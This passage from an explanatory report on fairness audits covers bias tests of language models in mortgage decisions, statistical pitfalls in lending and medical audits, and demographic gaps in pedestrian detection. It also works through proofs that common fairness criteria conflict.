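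A lender is unlikely to type an applicant's race into a prompt, so the team also tested less direct signals. With names that most people associate with Black or White Americans, the approval gap fell to 1.3 points and the rate gap to 0.10 points. When the prompt instead named the city with the largest or smallest Black share of residents in the applicant's state, the rate gap was 0.06 points and the approval gap was not significant. Names and cities can also suggest income or local house prices, so these tests isolate race less well than the first test.

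Adding the words "You should use no bias in making this decision" removed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap and reduced its rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. A prompt that cited fair-lending law helped less. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) suggests that lenders should not rely on either prompt. It examined the reasons that models assigned for refusals, using 8,373 pairs of applications drawn from records of real refusals. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the home was in a mostly White or mostly minority neighbourhood. Telling the models to avoid bias did not consistently reduce the disparities and sometimes widened them. It also increased the disparity in how often they gave the reason "Other", which an applicant can hardly contest.

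That audit used four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and a finance version of Llama. Neither mortgage study covers the leading models of late 2026. Bowen and colleagues say they do not expect lenders to use general-purpose models for underwriting without adapting them. Their results are a reason to test any language model that is given customers' names and addresses, but do not measure discrimination in actual lending.

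### Defaults among approved borrowers

An auditor can check a lender for bias by comparing how each group's loans turned out, which is called an outcome test. If the lender approves members of group B only when they are exceptionally safe, B's approved borrowers should default less than A's. But comparing average default rates can misidentify which group faces the stricter standard, even though the test seems to avoid the problem of judging each application.

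Suppose applicants have a default risk of 1%, 5% or 10%. If a lender accepts a risk of up to 10% in group A but only up to 5% in group B, it discriminates against group B.

| Approved borrowers | 1% risk | 5% risk | 10% risk | Average default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 10 | 10 | 2.3% |
| Group B | 20 | 80 | 0 | 4.2% |

The lender is stricter towards group B, since it accepts borrowers with a default risk of up to 10% in group A but only 5% in group B. B's approved borrowers still default almost twice as often as A's, because A has more very safe borrowers, who would be approved under either limit and who lower A's average default rate. Comparing the two averages therefore makes the lender look lenient towards B. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality, because most approved borrowers are well inside the margin between approval and refusal.

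An auditor who has the lender's scores can compare borrowers just above the cut-off, though this leaves far fewer loans to study. An auditor without the scores needs an event that changes who gets approved. Blattner and Nelson, for example, used the extra lending before bank examinations.

In an updated version of the language-model study, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) compared average delinquency by race in 1,000 approved mortgages. Black borrowers fell behind 1.1 percentage points more often than others, whose rate was 9.6%. The standard error was 4.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +9 points. The team calls the groups' delinquency similar, but the data are also consistent with a rate for Black borrowers anywhere from about a quarter of the others' rate to nearly double it. Even a precise figure would be an average across all approved borrowers, so it wouldn't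 show how often those who barely qualified fell behind.

### Comparing prices when someone else bears the risk

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues did not need default data for *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022). Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, buy many American mortgages and guarantee them against default. They charge lenders for this guarantee according to a published grid based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. A difference in default risk therefore gives the lender no reason to charge different rates to two borrowers in the same cell of the grid.

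Black and Latino borrowers nevertheless paid more. In a 2019 version of the paper, the gap was 0.079 percentage points on loans to buy a home and 0.036 points on refinancing. On a $300,000 loan, 0.079 points adds about $240 in interest in the first year. In that version, fintech lenders, which take applications online and price them by algorithm, had a gap about 40% smaller than face-to-face lenders. The published version instead found similar gaps at fintech and other lenders for mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee, and smaller fintech gaps only for loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

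An algorithm that never meets a borrower can still charge minority borrowers more, so personal prejudice cannot be the only cause of price gaps. Lenders may charge more where borrowers compare fewer offers. The interest rate is only part of the price, because a borrower can pay a larger upfront fee to get a lower rate. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found cost differences near zero between minority and otherwise identical White borrowers, but differences in access to loans even among applicants with the same bank and loan officer. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access and slightly larger gaps in cost.

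The findings of a study of loan refusals depend heavily on what the auditor knows about the applicants. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that recorded risk factors explained most of the racial differences in refusals. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, at least some of which was due to factors missing from the data. An auditor with fewer details about the applicants would have attributed more of the racial differences to the lenders.

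Controlling for more details can hide a disparity. Suppose a scoring system unfairly marks down group B, and loan officers always follow its recommendation. If an auditor compares only people with the same recommendation, the audit will show no gap in refusals between the groups, even though the system caused one.

### When nobody has recorded race

American mortgage lenders have to report applicants' race, but many other loans have no such record. In France, most of the financial firms in workshops with Chhun and colleagues at the supervisor ACPR collected only sex, age and place of residence, plus health data for some insurance. Without such records, an auditor who wants to study race has to estimate it.

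The usual American method combines surname and address. Let *s* be the share of people with a surname who belong to group B, *b* the share of all B's members who live in the applicant's neighbourhood, and *a* the same share for group A. If there are only two groups, the probability that the applicant belongs to B is

*sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *s*)*a*).

If half the people with a surname belong to group A and half to group B, and a neighbourhood is home to 0.1% of A's members and 0.4% of B's, then a person with that surname who lives there has an 80% probability of belonging to B. This calculation assumes that, within each group, people with different surnames are equally likely to live in the neighbourhood.

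Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 80% of A and 50% of B. If 80% of the people whom the auditor labels B really belong to it, their approval rate will be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%. If 10% of those labelled A are really in B, their rate will be 77%. The measured gap is then 21 points instead of 30. In general,

measured gap = true gap × (*q*₁ − *q*₂),

where *q*₁ is the share of true B members among people labelled B, and *q*₂ is their share among people labelled A.

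This correction works only if the mistakes are unrelated to approval, which is often untrue. Members of B who live in mostly A neighbourhoods are harder to identify and may also be richer. Suppose these members make up half of B, and the lender approves 70% of them but only 30% of the other half. If the auditor labels only the poorer half as B, and A is a much larger group, the measured gap is close to 50 points. The same method can therefore understate a gap at one lender and overstate it at another. If some applicants state their race, the auditor can use their answers to check the estimates and to test whether the errors are related to approval.

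### How many people an audit needs

The number of people in the data can give a false sense of precision. A miss rate uses only those who have the disease. If a hospital has records for 1,000 Black women and 2% of them have the disease, the rate rests on 20 patients. Its 95% confidence interval is approximately

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the miss rate and *n* the number of sick patients. If the model misses 6 of the 20, the miss rate is 30%, but the interval runs from about 10% to 50%.

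An audit with too little data can miss a real gap between groups, so finding no significant gap is not evidence of fairness. Chhun and colleagues recommend that auditors report the smallest gap they could have detected. With 100 sick patients in each of two groups and a miss rate of around 20%, an audit has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 16 percentage points. To have the same chance of detecting a 4-point gap, it needs about 1,600 in each group. Before testing GPT-4 Turbo, Bowen and colleagues calculated that they needed 962 applications per group to detect a 3.7-point difference in approvals.

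Repeating a test on the same cases doesn't replace a larger sample. The 1.7 million outputs in the study by Omar and colleagues came from 1,000 cases. If those cases are atypical, more outputs will only measure the models' reactions to atypical cases more precisely. Repetition does help measure the randomness in a model's answers. The November pain audit recommends reporting how much a model's answers vary when the input stays the same, because a small difference between groups may be no larger than this variation.

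Training is also partly random, so two models trained on the same data can have different gaps between groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained each of their models five times and based their confidence intervals on the differences between those runs. All five runs used the same test patients, so the intervals don't account for how the results might vary with other patients.

### Overlapping groups and false alarms

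A system's error rates can be equal by race and by sex but differ across combinations of the two. Suppose a model misses 30% of sick Black women and sick White men, but only 10% of sick Black men and sick White women. If the four groups are the same size, the miss rate is 20% for Black patients, White patients, women and men. Financial firms in the ACPR workshops almost always checked one characteristic at a time, which cannot reveal this pattern.

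Checking every combination of two sexes, five racial groups and five age bands means measuring results for 50 groups, some of which may contain only a few people. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left out groups with 15 or fewer members. Some auditors use 30 as a minimum, but Chhun and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate, because the number needed depends on the size of the gap and on how much outcomes vary. They suggest merging the smallest groups or widening the age bands, which makes the estimates steadier but can hide a problem in one of the merged groups.

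More groups also mean more false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, a test of a perfectly fair model has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. With 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

Chhun and colleagues cite this 64% figure for an audit of 20 subgroups. Real subgroups often share members, as women and Black women do, so the exact chance will differ.

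The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a gap counts as significant only if its P-value is below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of at least one false alarm at 5% or less but makes real gaps harder to find. In the earlier example with 100 sick patients per group, the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect rises from 16 to about 22 points.

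Auditors can limit this loss by naming a few groups in advance, based on known risks such as the oximeter error, and testing those first. They can still search the remaining combinations for large gaps, and software designed to find the worst-served group can help. But the worst of 50 groups will look bad partly by chance, so auditors need to confirm its gap in new data before changing the system in response.

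## Testing whether driving systems detect all pedestrians equally well

Nobody records the race, sex or age of the people a car drives past, so researchers who audit pedestrian detection have to judge these traits from street images. Annotators can usually see the people the system missed, so the researchers avoid the problem of selective labels that lenders face.

### How researchers compute a miss rate

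A camera-based detector is a neural network that turns one image into a list of boxes, each with a label such as "person" and a confidence score from 0 to 1. It usually produces several overlapping boxes for the same person, and a further step keeps the best one. The developer then discards every box that scores below a chosen threshold.

To check a detector's boxes, human annotators draw their own box around each pedestrian. The tester divides the area shared by the annotator's box and the detector's box by the total area they cover. Suppose the annotator's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels further right. They share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, an overlap of 60%. Most tests count a person as found if the overlap is at least 50%, and missed otherwise.

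A miss rate means little without the confidence threshold used to measure it. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), the general-purpose detector YOLOv12-S missed 6% of pedestrians with no threshold and 62% with a threshold of 0.75. The threshold also changes the gaps between groups. A larger version of the same detector missed people standing with their legs together more often than people with their legs apart, by 4.6 percentage points with no threshold and 15.7 points at 0.75.

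A false positive can't be assigned to a demographic group, because the system has detected a pedestrian where there is no person whose age or skin tone could be recorded. Auditors therefore compare only miss rates, the share of pedestrians in each group that the system fails to detect. This is one reason the conflict between fairness criteria affects pedestrian detection differently from lending.

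### Children and body size

The widest gap in the published tests is between children and adults. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors on four sets of street images and labelled 20,115 pedestrians by age, 591 of them children. In the revised version of the paper, renamed *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the detectors missed an average of 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults.

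The gap between adults and children persisted even in the two detectors with the lowest miss rates, which missed about 5% of adults and about 26% of children. With 591 children in the sample, sampling error is roughly 4 points either way, so chance cannot explain a 20-point difference. In the original version, the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set.

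The likeliest cause is size. A person's height in an image is approximately

*fH*/*d* pixels,

where *H* is their real height, *d* their distance from the camera, and *f* a constant that depends on the camera. If *f* is 1,000, an adult of 1.7 metres standing 20 metres away is 85 pixels tall, and a child of 1.1 metres is 55. Li and colleagues found that both children and missed pedestrians tended to have small boxes. But they did not compare children with adults whose boxes were the same size, so they cannot say how much of the gap comes from size and how much from, say, children's proportions or the way they move.

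The test may understate how much worse the detectors are at spotting children than adults. It covers only people who appear at least 50 pixels tall, which with the same camera includes adults up to 34 metres away but children only up to 22 metres. The children in the test are therefore closer to the car than the adults, on average, yet the detectors still miss them more often.

Researchers can use a simulator to compare pedestrians at the same distance from a car. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, placed computer-generated pedestrians in a virtual town and tested a detector called DETR. DETR detected small pedestrians less well than large ones. The difference disappeared close to the car, but that comparison used the detector's average confidence in the people it had found, so a child it missed entirely would not have lowered the average.

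### Pose and hidden legs

Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, far more data than earlier researchers had. The positions of the pedestrians' joints were already marked, so the team could sort people by pose automatically. The table gives average differences at a confidence threshold of 0.25, where the detectors missed 22% of people overall.

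| Comparison | Extra share missed |
|---|---|
| Legs together rather than apart or bent | 6.8 points |
| Arms straight rather than bent | 4.9 points |
| Side view rather than front view | 3.0 points |
| Side view rather than back view | 6.3 points |
| A hip, knee or ankle hidden rather than visible | 21.1 points |
| A shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden rather than visible | 12.2 points |
| An eye, ear or the nose hidden rather than visible | 4.7 points |

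The side view matters most for safety, since someone crossing in front of a car is usually side-on to it. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only the larger half of the figures, those over 110 pixels tall, every difference kept its direction and most barely changed. Size therefore doesn't explain the effects of pose. The causes may still overlap. For example, people who stand with their legs together may often be waiting in a crowd, where others partly hide them.

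Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not label age, sex or skin tone, so they cannot show which groups these weaknesses affect. Children are probably one such group, because a parked car that hides an adult's legs may hide most of a child.

### Darkness, rain and contrast

All groups are harder to detect at night. In the original version of their paper, Li and colleagues reported that the average miss rate for adults rose from 22% by day to 42% at night, and the rate for children from 44% to 68%. Men and women had equal miss rates by day, but at night the detectors missed 40% of women and 37% of men. In the revised version, they also report that the detectors miss women more often at night. The cause is unclear, and darkness alone does not explain this difference.

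Rain similarly raised the miss rate in the revised results by about 11 percentage points for both adults and children, leaving the gap between them at about 21 points. For three of the detectors, the age gap was no longer significant in wet weather. A shortage of data explains this better than Li and colleagues' suggestion that rain might reduce bias. Every detector's miss rate for children in the rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that only about 20 children appear in those images.

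Contrast had no consistent effect on the age gap, which was 18 points in both the lowest-contrast and the highest-contrast images and 21 in between.

A detector can look fairer in fog because it performs worse. In simulations by Pathiraja and colleagues, the largest difference in detection between body sizes fell from 9.5 points in clear air to 5.0 in the thickest fog, as performance declined for everyone. An auditor who reports only this difference would record an improvement.

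### Skin tone

The claim that driving systems are worse at detecting people with dark skin goes back to Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern's *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019). They tested eight detectors on American street images in which they had labelled 387 people as lighter-skinned and 100 as darker-skinned. They scored the detectors by average precision, which rises when a detector finds more people and falls when it draws more false boxes, measured across all confidence thresholds.

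When a box had to overlap the annotator's by 75%, average precision was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. At the usual 50%, the figures were 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors evidently found the two groups about equally well but drew looser boxes around darker-skinned people. The box in the earlier example, 10 pixels off to one side, would pass at 50% but fail at 75%. A loose box is much less serious than a missed person, but it can still do harm, because a car may use the box to judge how far away someone is.

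Even the 11-point difference is uncertain. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a figure based on 100 people could be off by 17 points. The gap remained when they removed partly hidden people from the test. It reversed in the night images, but only 15 of the people in them were darker-skinned.

The first version of Li and colleagues' study seemed to confirm the finding, with a miss rate 7.5 points higher for dark-skinned pedestrians. Nearly all of that gap came from two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had gaps of 31 and 28 points. The other six averaged 0.2 points. In the revised version, the overall gap is 0.44 points and not statistically significant. Three detectors show a significant difference, but all three miss light-skinned people more often. The original title, which warned about dark-skinned people, no longer matches the results.

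The two papers are also not fully independent. Li and colleagues used existing skin-tone labels for 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people, exactly the numbers that Wilson and colleagues had labelled in the training portion of the same image collection.

Pathiraja and colleagues used different images, from FACET, a collection for testing image models in general. DETR was best at detecting people with the lightest skin and worst at detecting those with the darkest. When the researchers removed every image that showed people of different skin tones together, the result mostly reversed. DETR then detected darker-skinned people more reliably, although it still gave higher confidence scores to the lighter-skinned people it detected. Removing those images also changed the kind of scene in the test, because crowds are more likely to include several skin tones. In the simulator, skin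 tone made little difference, but the researchers had only one virtual pedestrian for each tone, and clothes covered nearly everything except the face and hands.

There is therefore no firm evidence that camera detectors miss dark-skinned pedestrians more often. The revised results make a large average gap unlikely for those eight detectors on those images, but they cannot rule out a gap in a particular car's system. The original results for YOLOX and RetinaNet illustrate the risk of generalizing from a single detector.

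### Pedestrians who are rare in the training data

To check whether the small number of children had distorted their results, Li and colleagues discarded up to 80% of the adults, and the age gap hardly changed. But they changed only the test images, so this doesn't show whether training the detectors on more children would help.

Wilson and colleagues' training images contained 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people, so they made each error on a darker-skinned person count more in training. Tripling the weight of those errors raised average precision at 75% overlap from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people. The gap narrowed only from 6.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

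Standard benchmarks can hide how poorly a system detects children. Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) point out in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* that nuScenes, a large collection of driving data, labels children separately but merges them with adults into one "pedestrian" class in its official test. Adults dominate that class, so a detector can score well on it while doing badly on children. When they trained a detector that uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to recognise every class separately, its average precision for children was 0.1%.

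That figure counts a child labelled as an adult as an error, though a car would presumably brake for either, so it doesn't mean that the detector misses practically every child. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022), an earlier paper by the same group, reports 16.9% for children after adding a camera and giving partial credit for confusing similar classes. But under the definition that Ma and colleagues give, partial credit applies only when the detector labels an adult as a child, so a child labelled as an adult still doesn't count as found. Neither number is a miss rate, which would require counting a child as found under any human label.

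There is even less evidence about disabled pedestrians. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park and trained seven detectors on the images. Wheelchair users were among the easiest to detect. One of the better detectors had an average precision of 72% for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 44% for pedestrians without aids and 9% for cane users. Again, the low figure is largely due to misclassification, since the detectors often confused cane users with other pedestrians.

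These results show that a detector can learn to recognise wheelchair users from many examples, but not how well a car detects them if its training data contained hardly any. The people in the images were also graduate students acting as wheelchair users, filmed on one day from a pole 4 metres high. Few driving datasets label mobility aids.

### From a missed frame to a collision

All these tests score single images, but a car's camera takes many images a second, and its software tracks people from one to the next. Suppose a detector misses a child in 44% of frames and an adult in 24%, and each frame is independent of the others. The chance of missing the child ten times in a row is

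0.44¹⁰ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,700. For the adult it is about 1 in 1.6 million. The risk is now tiny for both, although the child's is more than 400 times the adult's. Frames are not really independent, however. Whatever hides a child in one frame, such as a parked van, is usually still there in the next. If a detector always misses the same people, ten frames are no better than one, and the miss rates stay at 44% and 24%. Single images cannot show where between these extremes a real car lies.

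Deployed cars may combine cameras with lidar and radar. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness should affect it less than it affects cameras. But fewer laser pulses hit a small body, which Ma and colleagues give as a reason why lidar-only detectors struggle to recognise children. The published studies tested research models, and carmakers' own systems could be much better.

A driving system can detect a pedestrian and still hit them. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off hours. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, had minor injuries. Federal investigators' preliminary findings, reported in Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026), were that the car detected the child and braked hard before the impact. This would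 count as a success in a detection test. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the school and the other children nearby.

The US investigation of a Waymo robotaxi that hit a child near an elementary school was the second recent one into how the company's cars behave near children (Bloomberg's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School*, 2026). In November, the regulator began another inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, over violations of school bus safety rules (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). These cases concern driving behaviour, which can endanger children even if the car detects them all.

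No robotaxi operator or safety regulator appears to have published detection or collision rates broken down by pedestrians' age, skin tone or disability. Investigations of individual incidents cannot provide these rates, because comparing the risk for children and adults, for example, requires knowing how many of each the cars passed safely.

### Fares and service areas

Transport software can also treat groups unequally through prices. In a 2021 analysis of 100 million ride-hailing trips in Chicago, Pandey and Caliskan found higher fares in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents and more poverty, but also in those with younger and better-educated residents. The city's data did not identify riders, so the analysis could compare fares only by neighbourhood. Differences in demand or in the kinds of trip people take could produce this pattern without any use of race. Robotaxi companies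 also decide where their cars operate, which determines who can get a ride and which pedestrians share the street with the cars. A count of cities, such as Waymo's 14, doesn't show which neighbourhoods the service covers.

### A test plan

A carmaker could run a much more useful test than the published ones, whether or not vehicle rules require it. The most important distance to test is the shortest one at which the car can still stop before reaching the pedestrian. The table assumes a reaction time of half a second, braking at 7 metres per second squared, and the camera from the earlier example.

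| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Height of a 1.7 m adult | Height of a 1.1 m child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m | 189 pixels | 122 pixels |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 81 pixels | 52 pixels |
| 70 km/h | 37 m | 46 pixels | 30 pixels |

At 70 km/h, both the adult and the child are below the 50-pixel minimum that Li and colleagues used, so a test with that minimum leaves out the people a fast car has to detect.

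1. **Groups.** Compare young children, older children and adults, lighter and darker skin, men and women, and people with and without wheelchairs, walkers or canes. Add a few combinations chosen in advance, such as children at night.
2. **Conditions.** Test by day and at night, in dry weather and rain, with dark and reflective clothing, and with people standing, crossing side-on and stepping out from behind a parked car. On a test track, the same dummy can repeat each scene with only one feature changed. Footage from real streets is still necessary, because dummies don't behave like children.
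3. **Distances.** Measure at the stopping distance for each speed, and at one and a half times and twice that distance. Compare groups at the same real distance, then again at the same height in pixels. If the gap between children and adults disappears in the second comparison, size is the cause, and a sharper camera may help more than extra images of children.
4. **Sample sizes.** Count people, not frames, since 150 images of one child are still one child. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² people. That is 84 per group for rates of 24% and 44%, but about 3,800 for rates of 2% and 3%, so a better system needs a larger test. Wilson and colleagues give stricter figures for confirming a 5-point gap in average precision, 12,000 lighter-skinned and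 4,000 darker-skinned people, because they use a bound that makes fewer assumptions about the errors.
5. **Outcome.** Run the complete system, with all its sensors and tracking, at the thresholds it uses on the road. For each group, report the share of people whom the car has not begun to brake for by the last point at which it could stop, with a confidence interval. Also report the speed at impact, since a car that starts braking from 50 km/h just 5 metres too late is still travelling at 30 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian. Publish the rate of needless braking alongside, because a developer can lower every group's miss rate by making the car brake at shadows.

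## The fairness criteria and the proof that they conflict

Auditors of pedestrian detectors can compare only miss rates across groups, so there is no other fairness criterion for equal miss rates to conflict with. In lending and medicine, false positives, false negatives and correct decisions all affect people whose group an auditor can record or estimate, so several quantities could be equal across groups. Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria, most of which belong to one of three families: demographic parity, equalised odds and sufficiency. When base rates differ between groups, no useful score can fully satisfy any two of these, except that a perfect predictor satisfies both equalised odds and sufficiency.

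The modern proofs grew out of the dispute over COMPAS, a score for predicting reoffending that ProPublica reported on in 2016. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups, and both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that when groups reoffend at different rates, an equally reliable label must have unequal error rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts that researchers studying educational and employment tests had found similar conflicts by the 1970s.

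### The criteria in words and symbols

Let *G* be an applicant's group, *D* the lender's decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) and *Y* the outcome (1 if the applicant would repay, 0 if not).

Demographic parity, also called independence, requires the lender to approve the same share of each group:

P(*D* = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *G* = B).

The outcome *Y* does not appear, so an auditor can check this criterion without knowing who would have repaid.

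Equalised odds, or separation, compares people who have the same outcome. Good borrowers must have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so must defaulters:

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = B), for *y* = 1 and *y* = 0.

With *y* = 1 this means equal miss rates, and with *y* = 0 equal false positive rates.

Sufficiency compares people who received the same decision. The approved must repay equally often in both groups, and the refused must include the same share of people who would have repaid:

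P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = *d*, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = *d*, *G* = B), for *d* = 1 and *d* = 0.

With *d* = 1, this criterion is equal positive predictive value. Many audits check only this case because of the selective labels problem. When the criterion is applied to a score *S* instead of a decision, people with the score *s* must repay equally often in both groups. If the share who repay is also *s*, the score is calibrated within groups.

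### Four lending rules for the same applicants

In the earlier example of two groups of 100 applicants, 80 in A and 50 in B would repay. This time the lender has a score that sorts the applicants into three bands.

| Score | Group A | Would repay | Group B | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 people | 72 | 20 people | 18 |
| 60% | 10 people | 6 | 40 people | 24 |
| 20% | 10 people | 2 | 40 people | 8 |

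The score is calibrated within groups because each band has the same repayment rate in A and B. The lender still has to turn the score into decisions. Each cell in the next table gives the figure for A, then the figure for B.

| Rule | Approved | Good borrowers approved | Defaulters approved | Repayment among the approved | Would have repaid among the refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top band only | 80%, 20% | 90%, 36% | 40%, 4% | 90%, 90% | 40%, 40% |
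| Top band in A, top two in B | 80%, 60% | 90%, 84% | 40%, 36% | 90%, 70% | 40%, 20% |
| Top two bands in both | 90%, 60% | 97.5%, 84% | 60%, 36% | 87%, 70% | 20%, 20% |
| 60 people from each group | 60%, 60% | 67.5%, 84% | 30%, 36% | 90%, 70% | 65%, 20% |

A lender that needs a repayment probability above 80% to make money, like the one in the first section, would approve only the top band. This fully satisfies sufficiency for both approved and refused applicants. But a good borrower in A has a 90% chance of getting a loan, while a good borrower in B has a 36% chance, because 32 of B's 50 good borrowers are in the lower bands. The X-ray model in the example with older and younger patients missed more disease in the younger patients for the same reason.

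The lender can bring the error rates closer together by lowering the approval threshold for B alone. Approving B's middle band raises the share of B's good borrowers who get loans to 84%, close to A's 90%, and the share of its defaulters who get loans to 36%, close to A's 40%. Approved borrowers then have a 90% chance of repaying in A and a 70% chance in B.

To make the error rates exactly equal, the lender has to choose some borrowers at random. Suppose it approves a random 75 of the 80 people in A's top band, everyone in B's top two bands, and a random 2.3% of B's lowest band (about one person). It then approves 84.4% of the good borrowers and 37.5% of the defaulters in each group. Approved borrowers still repay at different rates, 90% in A and 69% in B.

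A single lower cut-off for everyone does not equalise much either. If the lender approves the top two bands in both groups, 87% of approved borrowers in A repay, compared with 70% in B, even though the score is calibrated. Chouldechova points out that calibration does not guarantee equal predictive values at a given cut-off. This is the inframarginality problem again, because most of A's approved borrowers are far above the cut-off.

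To satisfy demographic parity, the lender approves the 60 highest-scoring people in each group. In A they all come from the top band, and 54 repay. In B they fill the top two bands, and 42 repay. The lender now approves 67.5% of A's good borrowers and 84% of B's, and the repayment rate among approved borrowers is 20 points higher in A.

### An identity that ties the error rates together

None of these rules satisfied two criteria at once, and no cleverer rule would have done better. The reason lies in how the four cells of an error table depend on one another. Take a group of *n* people with base rate *p*. It has *np* good borrowers, and the lender approves all of them except those it misses:

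true positives = *np*(1 − FNR).

There are *n*(1 − *p*) people who would default, and the lender wrongly approves a share FPR of them:

false positives = *n*(1 − *p*)FPR.

If PPV is the positive predictive value, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

*n*(1 − *p*)FPR = *np*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing both sides by *n*(1 − *p*) gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

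When the lender approves only the top band, A has *p* = 0.8, PPV = 0.9 and FNR = 0.1, so its false positive rate is 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 40%. B has *p* = 0.5, PPV = 0.9 and FNR = 0.64, so its rate is 1 × 1/9 × 0.36 = 4%, and both rates match the table.

Suppose a system has a predictive value of 90% and a miss rate of 10% in both groups. The last two factors are the same for A and B, but the first is 4 for A and 1 for B, so the false positive rate has to be 40% in A and 10% in B. The designer can choose any two of the three quantities for a group, and the base rate then fixes the third.

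This argument has a gap when every approved borrower repays, because (1 − PPV)/PPV is then zero and so is the false positive rate, whatever the base rate. A cautious lender could approve half of the good borrowers in each group, 40 in A and 25 in B, and no defaulters. Both groups would then have a PPV of 100%, a miss rate of 50% and a false positive rate of zero. But 40 of the 60 people refused in A would have repaid, compared with 25 of the 75 in B, so the lender's decisions satisfy sufficiency only for the approved.

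### The proof for scores

Chouldechova's identity applies to yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone has chosen a cut-off. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** In each group, a share *s* of the people with the score *s* are positives.
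- **Balance for the positive class.** Good borrowers have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class.** Defaulters have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions are weaker than requiring equalised odds at every cut-off, because they compare only average scores. A proof that they conflict with calibration therefore also applies to the stricter criterion.

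**Step 1.** A group has *N* people, of whom *μ* are positives. In a band of *m* people who all have the score *s*, calibration means that *sm* are positives. Their scores also add up to *sm*. Since the two totals are equal in every band, the whole group's scores add up to *μ*.

**Step 2.** Let *x* be the average score of the group's negatives and *y* that of its positives. There are *N* − *μ* negatives and *μ* positives, so

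(*N* − *μ*)*x* + *μy* = *μ*.

**Step 3.** Move *μy* to the right-hand side and divide by *N*. With *p* = *μ*/*N* as the base rate,

*x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

**Step 4.** This holds in each group separately. If the score also satisfies both balance conditions, *x* and *y* are the same in A and B, so

*p*ᴀ/(1 − *p*ᴀ) × (1 − *y*) = *p*ʙ/(1 − *p*ʙ) × (1 − *y*).

**Step 5.** If *y* is not 1, the factor 1 − *y* cancels and leaves *p*ᴀ = *p*ʙ. If *y* = 1, then *x* = 0 by step 3. Since all scores lie between 0 and 1, every positive must then score exactly 1 and every negative exactly 0, so the score predicts perfectly.

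All three conditions can therefore hold together only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect.

In the loan example, good borrowers have an average score of 0.86 in A and 0.644 in B, while defaulters average 0.56 and 0.356. The defaulters' averages match step 3, which gives 4 × (1 − 0.86) = 0.56 for A and 1 × (1 − 0.644) = 0.356 for B. Defaulters in A score almost as high, on average, as good borrowers in B.

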